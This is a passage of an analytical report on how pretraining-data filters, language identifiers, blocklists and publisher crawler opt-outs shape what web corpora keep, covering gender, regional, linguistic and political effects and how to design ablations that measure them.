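Most filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. With GPT-3's filter, the strict rule kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organisations'. Individuals' pages also scored higher in 46 of the 50 topics, so the difference is not just due to online shops. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

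Earlier research had suggested that some language-processing models favour wealthier countries, so the researchers also checked whether pages from rich countries scored higher. They found weak correlations between a country's GDP and its scores on three filters, but none was significant without China, which has a very large economy and some of the lowest scores. This does not contradict the school newspaper study's finding about richer neighbourhoods, because national GDP does not measure differences within a country.

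### How English pages fail an English test

A language identifier usually gives one score to a whole page, which works badly for a page in two languages. Suppose a bicycle maker in Osaka describes each model in English and repeats the description in Japanese. The page might get an English score of 0.6. It would pass LLaMA's threshold of 0.5 but fail RefinedWeb's 0.65 and C4's 0.99, so those two pipelines would drop the English text along with the Japanese.

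*AboutMe* offers good evidence that this happens often. The researchers ran the identifiers on each paragraph separately and found that regions with low English scores had more paragraphs in other languages (average correlation −0.79). The languages were the expected ones, such as Chinese in Eastern Asia, Spanish in Latin America and Polish in Eastern Europe.

Some of those paragraphs were actually in English. Language identifiers can mistake a list of products, personal names or foreign place names for another language. A site in Chennai that lists its local branches is therefore more likely to be misidentified than one in Chicago, even if both are entirely in English.

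A developer could score paragraphs instead of pages and keep only the English ones. This would keep the bicycle descriptions, but it would still remove short paragraphs full of names, and some pages would lose sentences from the middle. Lowering the threshold for whole pages is simpler and lets in more text in other languages.

The true losses are probably larger than *AboutMe* reports. Its dataset includes only pages with an English score above 0.5, so the lowest-scoring pages were excluded before the audit began.

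### Small languages and large neighbours

In a multilingual corpus, language identification errors can also leave a small language with more wrongly labelled pages from a related larger language than pages of its own. Suppose a crawl has 10 million pages in a large language and 1,000 in a small neighbour. An identifier that recognises 95% of the small language's pages finds 950 of them. If it also mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small language, it adds 10,000 wrong ones, and fewer than one in eleven pages labelled as the small language is correct.

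*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus that extends FineWeb's methods to more than a thousand languages, reports that pages wrongly assigned to a small language sometimes made up over 90% of its data. About a third of 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%. For these languages, the developers kept only pages containing words common in that language and rare elsewhere.

Such a text filter can easily be too strict, particularly for a language that has no settled spelling or shares most of its words with English. The developers noticed this with English-based pidgins, so they restored rejected pages whose URL included the language's code, its name or a related domain ending.

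This cleaning still made some mistakes. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025), which presents a tool for identifying French-based creoles, also describes a search of the pages that the cleaning had removed. Most of the creole pages recovered were in the right language, or at least the right group of creoles (those of the Americas or those of the Indian Ocean). They included Bible translations, song lyrics and web forums. A few hundred such pages matter far more for a language with little text online than they would for English.

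Even when a filter identifies languages correctly, a single quality threshold could remove much more of one language than of another. *propella-1* (2026) compared FineWeb2's German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish pages, which had all gone through the same pipeline. The languages differed considerably in how commercial and informative their pages were, probably because their parts of the web differ. The comparison covers only pages that the pipeline kept, so it does not show how much of each language was removed.

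Speakers of a language can notice faults that don't show up in a corpus's statistics, but reading samples by hand is slow, and a developer has to repeat the work for each new version. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of FineWeb2's Slovak pages, proposes turning the findings into tests that a developer can run each time the corpus is rebuilt. The tests still have to come from people who know Slovak. The paper also lists two other audits from 2026, one of Lombard and one of Wikipedias in languages other than English. The removal rates given above for dialects, occupations and regions all come from English pages, so they may not hold for Slovak or Spanish.

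### Filters that react to the people a page mentions

A filter can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They identified people named in the documents and used Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 usable mentions of people. "Post-colonial" refers roughly to people from outside the West and to minorities such as African Americans.

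The table gives the share of each group's mentions that seven filters removed. The C4 word list appears in the study as the Shutterstock lexicon.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
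| FastText (hate speech) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, WebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically make women less visible in training data. The first five rows of the table mostly support this, but Hatebase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and Perspective's rates are almost identical for all four groups.

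The quality filters have the opposite effect, and a much larger one. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The C4 word list lowers that share to 21.2%, while the WebText quality filter raises it to 24.7%. A developer who used both would probably end up with a larger share than in the original crawl. An auditor who tested only one filter could get the direction of the overall change wrong. The overall increase would not make the word list fair, because the two filters remove different text.

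Part of the word list's gap also comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences flagged by the harm filters, but was not in the top five before filtering. A developer may well want to remove sentences about pornographic actors. The study does not give removal rates that exclude these sentences, so it's unclear how much of the gap concerns women in other occupations.

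Quality filters cannot replace harm filters. The WebText filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so it was more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an unflagged one.

A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at gender identity and world regions. In its sample, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The sample included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates.

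A sample of only flagged sentences can even reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention group A and 10,000 mention group B. A word list flags 100 of A's sentences, and other filters flag another 100. For group B, the list flags 300 and the other filters another 900. The list accounts for 50% of A's flagged sentences and only 25% of B's, although it removes three times as many sentences about B. To show which group loses more, the researchers would need to include each group's unflagged sentences.

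The researchers also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, including a medical description of warts. This suggests that many removals are unnecessary, but 88.5% is not a precise estimate of how many, because the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also judged single sentences, while a developer has to decide about whole pages.

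### What nobody has measured for domain lists

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted their filtering methods into eight kinds. Their experiment did not include one of these kinds, URL blocklists, for which the survey's only example is the Falcon models' RefinedWeb. Such lists are more common now than in the survey, since newer pipelines use UT1 too.

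The evidence about which groups domain lists affect still consists of individual cases, such as Têtu, and general admissions, such as Okazaki and colleagues' remark that their Japanese hostname list caught many harmless sites. No audit has measured what share of any region's, occupation's or community's sites is on UT1 or a similar list.

Results for page filters are a poor substitute for results on domain blocklists. A page filter that removes 31% of a region's pages usually leaves some text from most of its larger sites, while a domain blocklist removes all of a site or none of it. This difference matters most for small languages. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* describes material in which a single local newspaper supplied most of the creole text from Réunion. Wrongly adding that newspaper to a blocklist could therefore remove most of what a model might have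 learned of the language.

An auditor could start with the data from *AboutMe*, which already has labels for 10.3 million hostnames, and count how many sites in each group match each UT1 category. If the list matched 0.7% of hostnames, about the share of pages it matched in RefinedWeb's test, a group of roughly 1,400 sites would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. Central Asia, the smallest region in the data, has 4,600 sites. The auditor should report sites and pages separately, since one large platform can dominate a page count.

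The data has no labels for race or gender and covers only sites with pages in English, so auditing other groups would require separate directories.

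## Checking the political balance of the news that remains

Removal rates would show whether a filter removes more from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones, but nobody has published them. Researchers have instead measured what remains by counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents in finished corpora and checking which outlets still allow AI crawlers.

### Counting documents

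In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues analysed six datasets behind three families of open models: RefinedWeb, The Pile and four datasets used for Olmo 3, two of them for finetuning. The corpora were too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and The Pile. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection and requires reading the corpus only once.

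Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as political. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

The datasets had between 1.66 and 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different classifier and Olmo 2's data instead of Olmo 3's, the ratios ranged from 2.3 to about 12. The highest ratio came from a finetuning dataset with only 242 right-leaning documents, while the four pretraining datasets ranged from 2.3 to 3.1. Most documents were neutral, usually because they had nothing to do with politics. In RefinedWeb, the earlier classifier labelled 3.0% of documents left-leaning and 1.3% right-leaning.

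These ratios are sensitive to mistakes on neutral text because there is so much of it. When Ceron and colleagues tested the earlier classifier on news articles that people had already labelled, it marked 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right. A corpus of only neutral news would have seemed to lean left by 2.6 to 1, which is more than the ratio the classifier found in RefinedWeb. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a recipe or a product page is much harder to mistake for politics than a news report. But the current rule, which requires only one political label out of two, doesn't guard against this kind of error.

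### Counting outlets

Counting documents by outlet avoids the problem, because no program has to judge each document's politics. Ceron and colleagues matched documents to 94 of the most visited American news outlets of 2019. People had labelled 4,434 articles from these outlets, about 47 from each. An outlet counted as left if more of its articles were labelled left than right, and as right if the reverse was true.

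Left outlets supplied 1.34% of the RefinedWeb sample and right outlets 0.22%, so the left share of the matched documents is

1.34 / (1.34 + 0.22) = 85.9%

In the two other datasets that the researchers could check this way, the left share was 84.6% and 79.9%.

However, the list has 74 left outlets and 20 right outlets. If every outlet supplied the same number of documents, the left share of documents would be 74/94, or 78.7%. The dataset with a 79.9% left share is only 1.2 percentage points above that. The paper's significance tests compare the left share with an even split rather than with 78.7%, so they do not show that left outlets are over-represented relative to their number.

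In RefinedWeb, the average left outlet supplied about 0.018% of documents and the average right outlet about 0.011%. If each side had the same number of outlets, the left share would be 62%. The same correction in the earlier version of the paper also gave 62%.

The rule also classed every outlet on the list as left or right, although annotators judged 60% of the articles to be neutral, 26% left and 14% right. An outlet with five left articles, four right ones and 38 neutral ones counts as left, just as an outlet with 47 left articles does. Much of the "left" text in this count must therefore be neutral reporting.

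The left share of RefinedWeb's political text is 69% if one counts documents by their content (with the earlier classifier), 86% if one counts them by outlet, and 62% if one compares average outlets. All three are above half, which is good evidence that the text leans at least somewhat left by American standards, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the method.

### Do developers' filters cause the lean?

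Ceron and colleagues also compared what the political documents in each corpus support. For each of eight policy issues, a language model marked documents as supporting or opposing it, and the researchers calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1 to 1. The table gives five of the eight stances, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
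|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Stricter migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The documents clearly favour environmental protection but divide almost evenly on migration. RefinedWeb and The Pile have nearly identical stances, although their developers filtered them differently. RefinedWeb relied on a blocklist and text rules, while The Pile used a quality classifier for its Common Crawl pages and added many curated sources. Stances correlated at 0.96 on average across all pairs of pretraining corpora.

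A correlation between corpora can't establish that filtering makes no political difference, because it doesn't measure how strongly each corpus leans. If every stance in one corpus were only half as strong as in another, the first would lean much less to the left, but the correlation between them would still be 1. Ceron and colleagues did find significant differences in the strength of some stances. The corpora also draw most of their text from the web, so a lean common to all of them could come from what people publish, what crawlers find, or filters that every developer uses. Separating these causes would require counting the 94 outlets' pages in a raw crawl and again after each filter.

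RefinedWeb's blocklist is an unlikely cause. None of its ten categories covered the press, and the hate and racism category, which was the most likely to contain political sites, had only 390 entries. A broader list could have had more effect, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents tend to come from different kinds of site. In the main web corpus for Olmo 2, blogs among the 25 largest sources supplied 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones. Well-known news outlets supplied 7% of right-leaning documents and 11% of left-leaning ones. If Penedo and colleagues had not taken popular blogging platforms off their list, RefinedWeb would probably have lost a larger share of its right-leaning text than of its left-leaning text.

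Stricter selection may have a similar effect. Late in pretraining, Olmo 2's developers used a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset. In that dataset, well-known news outlets among the top 25 sources supplied 14% of left-leaning documents but 1% of right-leaning ones, and the overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rose from 2.8 to 3.1. But this is weak evidence about filtering, because the developers also changed the mix of sources.

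### Does the lean show up in models?

To compare the data with models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including a proposal for free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions, so that no single phrasing would decide the result. The researchers combined the answers into stances on the same eight issues. The average correlation between models' stances and those of their training data was 0.88.

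Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. One difficulty is that the corpora are too similar to tell apart. The stances of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, its correlation with The Pile's must be at least

0.88 × 0.997 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.997²)) ≈ 0.84

even if the model never trained on The Pile. A high correlation therefore can't identify which corpus shaped a model, let alone which filter. It would also appear if models and documents both reflected opinions that are common among people who write online.

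### What would count as balance?

A developer who wanted to correct the lean would need a target balance. In a hypothetical country, left-leaning outlets publish 1,000,000 articles a year and right-leaning ones publish 250,000, but readers spend 45% of their time on the left-leaning outlets. A corpus contains 86,000 of the left-leaning articles and 14,000 of the right-leaning ones.

| Standard of balance | Left share it requires | Left share in the corpus | Difference |
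|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 86% | 36 points |
| Shares of the audience | 45% | 86% | 41 points |
| Shares of what outlets publish | 80% | 86% | 6 points |

Equal shares are easy to explain, and they suit a developer who wants a model to know both sides' arguments equally well. A developer would have to discard about five of every six documents from left outlets in RefinedWeb, or repeat those from right outlets six times, to make the shares equal. The developer would also have to decide where the centre is, and a Norwegian and a Texan would put it in different places. Equal shares can also mislead on questions of fact. A corpus with as many articles denying an election result as reporting it would be balanced, but it would not reliably show who won.

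Using audience shares as the target avoids giving extra weight to outlets that publish a lot and have few readers. But it favours outlets that are already large. A global model also has no obvious audience to match, since readers in India, Britain and the United States would give very different targets.

Only the third standard, the share of what outlets publish, can show what a filter did. In the example, the corpus keeps 8.6% of left-leaning articles and 5.6% of right-leaning ones, so collection and filtering together favoured the left, but by much less than the 86% suggests. A weakness of using this standard as a target is that anyone can raise their share by publishing more, as the Pravda network could by generating more articles with its software.

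Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal shares. The earlier version of their paper suggested removing heavily politicised text altogether. That would have removed about 4.4% of the documents in RefinedWeb, by the earlier classifier's count. It would also remove the texts in which each side makes its own case, which a model needs to explain a political dispute well.

### A blocklist that publishers write

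Whatever political balance a developer aims for, publishers affect the result by opting out of crawling. An opt-out works like an entry on a domain blocklist, but the site's owner usually writes it, often for commercial reasons rather than because of a view about what a model should learn. Each publisher decides only for its own site, so nobody chooses the overall balance.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Of these, 34.2% barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data.

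| Media Bias/Fact Check's label | Outlets that bar GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

If 100 neutral, 100 left and 100 right outlets each published the same amount, opt-outs at these rates would leave about 42 neutral, 80 left and 96 right outlets. The neutral share of the corpus would fall from 33% to 19%, and the right share would rise from 33% to 44%.

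One organisation assigns both the political and factual labels, and one-sidedness lowers an outlet's factual score, so the two labels are not independent evidence. The outlets it calls neutral are probably largely the same ones it rates highly for factual reporting. Size may also explain some of the gap. Of the million most visited websites of all kinds, 10.6% barred GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. If neutral outlets tend to be larger, they may block more often because they have lawyers and web staff. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not control for size.

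They also used a measure that doesn't depend on Media Bias/Fact Check. Earlier researchers had linked half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored websites by who shared them, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). Among 15,200 scored domains, 18.5% of those scoring between −0.5 and 0.5 barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those further left and 7.0% of those further right.

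Both measures show that partisan sites block less, so that finding is fairly solid. They differ on whether left-leaning sites block more than right-leaning ones, possibly because the audience scores cover many sites that are not news outlets. Some of these "hyperpartisan" sites are probably universities and churches whose visitors tend to vote the same way. The word pairs most typical of the far-left group include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", while those of the far-right group include "Jesus" with "God".

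FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, so the relevant crawler is Common Crawl's CCBot. In September 2022, before most AI opt-outs, 2.6% of the domains with balanced audiences and 3.0% of the others barred CCBot. The political gap has opened since then, and by 2025 the balanced domains barred both CCBot and GPTBot clearly more often than the others did.

An opt-out also affects some developers more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets including The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers but barred its competitors'. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. Two developers with identical filters could therefore have quite different selections of news.

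### Is partisan text a growing share of FineWeb?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that between FineWeb's releases for 2020 and 2025, tokens from sources with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Tokens from hyperpartisan right sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and those from hyperpartisan left sources rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. The size of the change is uncertain because they do not specify what these percentages are shares of.

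These figures cannot all have the same denominator. Hyperpartisan news sites cannot have supplied 38% of all tokens in a corpus full of shops, forums and recipes. The partisan percentages are more likely shares of the text from rated outlets. High-factual outlets could hardly account for less than half a percent of that text, so their figure is probably a share of the whole corpus.

The choice of denominator affects what the trend means. By the audience measure, hyperpartisan domains went from 27.7% of tokens to 31.0%, presumably of the tokens from scored domains. If balanced domains lost 15% of their text and the partisan ones gained nothing, the share would rise by exactly that much:

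27.7 / (27.7 + 0.85 × 72.3) ≈ 31%

A reader might picture a flood of new propaganda when all that happened was that some moderate sites left.

The paper's discussion gives a third set of figures, in which hyperpartisan left and right domains grew by 54.6% and 43.5% after 2023 while balanced ones shrank by 11.3%. If these are changes in shares of one total, hyperpartisan domains must have made up 17% to 21% of it at the start, which is hard to reconcile with 27.7% in 2020. All the figures show a shift toward hyperpartisan domains, but none is reliable enough to use as an estimate.

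Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that opt-outs caused the trend. Most AI opt-outs came after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would respect them. A comparison of 2020 with 2025 therefore includes more than three years before most opt-outs, when other things could have changed the mix.

### Existing text and new text

The two studies' findings can both be true because they measure different things. Ceron and colleagues counted text that developers already had and found that corpora lean left. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti mainly counted permissions to collect more text, and found that opt-outs remove more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones.

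A rough calculation combines them. If left and right outlets in RefinedWeb withdrew at the rates in the table above, 1.34% would become 1.08% and 0.22% would become 0.21%. The left share would fall only from 85.9% to about 84%. But many of the outlets that count as left in RefinedWeb might count as neutral for Media Bias/Fact Check. If all of them withdrew at the neutral rate of 58%, the left share would fall to about 73%. Either way, most of the remaining text would still come from outlets on the left of that list, while a larger part of it would come from partisan ones. (The calculation treats all outlets as equally large. The result would be different if the biggest ones withdrew first.)

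Neither study shows that a developer's blocklist caused the lean. A blocklist also can't restore the 55% of outlets with high factual scores that don't permit crawling. If a developer used reliability ratings to remove the low-scoring outlets, nearly all of which do permit it, the remaining news would come from the other 45% of high-scoring outlets and from outlets with mixed records.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how often a model trains on each group's text to offset different rates of blocking. Since 42% of neutral outlets and 95.9% of right-leaning outlets still permit crawling, their text would get weights of about 2.4 (1/0.42) and 1.04 (1/0.959). This restores the groups' original proportions if the outlets that permit crawling resemble those that block it, which is doubtful. For example, if a national newspaper blocks crawling, repeating a small local paper's articles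 doesn't replace the national paper's foreign reporting.

Developers can also apply opt-outs retroactively to text already collected, as *Apertus* did. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, had barred Common Crawl from those same pages. An ablation is needed to measure how much performance a model loses when developers respect such requests.

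### Opt-outs in 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single opt-out from AI training, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard*. Until now, publishers have had to name every company's crawlers in robots.txt and add new ones as they appear. The new signal lets a publisher write one rule for AI training, with exceptions for parts of the site. Meta supports the idea but has not committed to it.

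Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, has not yet approved it. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, points out that existing rules against all crawlers would not count as an opt-out from training. Many publishers may not expect this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64.1% of robots.txt files contain only rules for all crawlers, and under the draft none of those files contains a preference about training.

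The draft permits training unless a publisher objects, a default that publisher advocates have criticised. It favours companies and organisations that follow such developments, so a small newspaper with no web staff may permit training without knowing it. The political gap in blocking could widen if well-staffed neutral outlets adopt the signal first, or narrow because a one-line rule is easier for everyone else to adopt. AI companies are also on different schedules: Anthropic has started to implement the signal, OpenAI promises support in the coming months, Microsoft will respect it from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to do so during 2027.

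A publisher that opts out may also give up more than it intended. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will apply the signal to Gemini's use of web pages to support its answers, as well as to training. Kessler explains that a publisher that wants to stay in those answers will have to add a separate rule. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as AI opt-outs on March 1, 2027, so publishers that rely on them will need another way to opt out.

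The signal is voluntary, and it doesn't cover every way of obtaining a site's text. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or text bought from other scrapers, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Bannister still thinks it has some value as one control among many.

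Some publishers no longer rely on requests. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only those on an allowlist. A new AI company therefore starts out excluded, which reverses the draft's default.

Common Crawl is under particular pressure because so many developers use its archive. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 count by the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites surveyed barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, more than barred OpenAI's or ByteDance's. In June, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal letter on behalf of American publishers, demanding that it stop collecting their protected content and remove what the archive already holds (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Digital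 Content Next also questioned whether Common Crawl follows opt-out requests. Common Crawl publishes a register of these requests, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites.

Deletion would affect text already in the archive as well as the supply of new text. The Guardian, which is on the register, was one of the two largest sources of left-leaning documents in the web data for Olmo 2. If Common Crawl removed the articles of everyone on the register, a corpus built from the archive afterwards could have a noticeably different political balance from one built earlier with the same blocklist. Developers who had already downloaded the older snapshots would still have the articles.

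## Testing what an exclusion does to the model

If Common Crawl deleted the Guardian's articles, a model trained on the archive might hardly change. Other sites report the same events, some copy whole articles, and later finetuning may override what the model learned from any one newspaper. But losing a much smaller site could matter a great deal if it held most of the text on some subject. A developer has to run an ablation to find out how much a given exclusion changes the model.

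### Designing the ablation

Suppose a developer wants to know how excluding every news outlet below a certain reliability rating affects a model. The full corpus has 100 billion tokens, and these outlets supply 2 billion of them. The developer trains model A on the full corpus and model B on the corpus without the outlets, using the same architecture, settings and number of training tokens for both.

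To keep the number of tokens equal, the developer has to fill a gap of 2 billion tokens, and the filling affects the result:

measured difference = effect of losing the outlets + effect of gaining the replacement

Filling the gap with encyclopedia articles may improve model B's science performance even if the outlets did no harm. Repeating text already in the corpus avoids adding a new source, but model B then trains on less unique text. If the developer leaves the gap open, model B gets less training.

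A third model, C, helps separate the two effects. Its training data has 2 billion randomly chosen tokens removed and the same replacement added as in model B's. The difference between B and C then shows how the outlets compare with ordinary text from the same corpus.

Scores also vary by chance, because each training run starts from random values and reads the text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the developer trains n models of each kind, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

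s × √(2/n)

With s at 0.5 points and one model of each kind, a difference of up to about 1.4 points (two standard errors) could easily be due to chance. With eight models of each kind, that threshold falls to 0.5 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a single model of 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time. Eight runs each of models A, B and C would take 480,000 hours, which is why most published ablations have only one run per condition.

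A developer can save compute by training one model most of the way and then finishing it twice, once with the disputed source and once without. Another way is to fit many experiments into a single training run, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes. In one of its experiments, the researchers inserted news articles, either whole or split into seven paragraphs, in one, ten or 100 copies, and left out one set of articles for comparison. This method suits tests of whether a model learns particular articles, but it is less suitable for testing effects on the model's opinions, because all the articles influence the same model.

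The choice of tests matters as much as the training. The developer in this example needs at least three kinds:

- **Knowledge:** questions about events that the removed outlets covered, as well as general benchmarks
- **Opinion:** political statements in many different wordings, since added pretraining on Chinese state news changed a model's answers about China in a way that a science test would miss
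- **The removed text itself:** perplexity on articles from the excluded outlets that neither model trained on

Asking a model factual questions may not be enough to test what it knows. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time, but in a game that required decisions based on the same facts, choices that followed the false answer rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some models showed the reverse, giving the right answer to the direct question but still leaning towards the false one in their decisions. Training on true corrections restored the models' factual answers but not their decisions.

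### The Pretrainer's Guide

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of large ablations for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile, finetuned each one on the tasks being tested, and compared the results with those of a model trained on unfiltered text. They filtered for quality with the classifier used for PaLM and for toxicity with Perspective. They also reversed each filter to remove the text it rated best.

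| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, lenient | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Quality, reversed | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, lenient | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity, stricter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity, reversed | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues warn that toxicity filtering may lower scores simply because it leaves less text. The table allows a rough check of this. Three of the filters kept 73–76% of the text, but scores changed by +1.2%, −2.0% and −3.1%, so it matters which text a filter removes.

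Models trained on data filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. Models trained with the reversed toxicity filter were the best at identifying it. The quality filters made models produce more toxic text, perhaps partly because the classifier rated books highly, and books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

In another experiment, the researchers removed one group of sources at a time from The Pile, without replacing it. Removing Common Crawl, 27% of the text, lowered average question-answering scores by 4.8%, and removing books, only 7% of the text, lowered them by 2.7%. Removing a source did not always lower scores in its own subject. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% without academic papers but fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl. Scores on biomedical questions, however, fell by 5.8% without the medical archive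 PubMed, so other sources did not make up for its removal.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, each condition had one run, and people today mostly give models instructions instead of finetuning them for each task.

### Training without sites that opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer respects crawler opt-outs. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site blocked at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens from the filtered version. Because FineWeb-Edu is much larger than 100 billion tokens, other text from the same corpus replaced the removed pages.

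The average score over ten general benchmarks was 42.5 with the opted-out sites and 42.8 without them. This small difference is weak evidence that the exclusion had no effect, because chance strongly affected the individual scores. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the model trained without the sites scored 5.3 points higher, and removing newspapers and medical sites is unlikely to have caused that gain.

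In other tests, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at answering questions based on tables, lists and databases, and questions with facts altered to deceive a model.

The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without text from the largest opted-out sites on a subject. Adding the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on questions about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding sites on subjects other than the one tested changed scores by at most 1.1 points, so these modest gains are probably real. They did not appear consistently in a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, which suggests that small, short experiments can miss what a specialised source contributes.

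General knowledge may have survived because copies of the removed text remained in the corpus. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a 50-token passage with a New York Times page, and afterwards 0.267% still did. The researchers inspected the remaining matches and found that many were articles republished by other sites. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports a similar limit for individual facts. Removing documents relevant to a fact generally made models less likely to learn it, but they sometimes learned it anyway.

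Fan and colleagues also conclude that the model lost specific knowledge from the New York Times. Its score on 1,000 questions about the newspaper's articles fell from 28.9 to 27.5, but a gap of 1.4 points on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

### What happens when news is removed

In a further run, Fan and colleagues excluded 1,158 news publishers from the corpus that already respected opt-outs, which removed about another 4% of its tokens. The benchmark average went from 42.8 to 42.6. Scores did not fall on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

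This is the closest published test of what a blocklist of newspapers would do to an English model, but it understates what news contributes. Many of the largest publishers were already missing from the data because they had opted out, and FineWeb-Edu's educational filter had removed much of the remaining news before the experiment began. None of the tests covered opinions or local events.

News mattered more in a Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), in which de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without newspapers and books whose publishers control the rights. The model trained with this material scored 6.7% higher on average over 28 tasks. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but the corpus without the material had only 40 billion words, against 82 billion for the other. The smaller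 corpus was therefore repeated about three times in training and the larger one about twice, so some of the gain may come from less repetition. The larger corpus also had more text in other languages.

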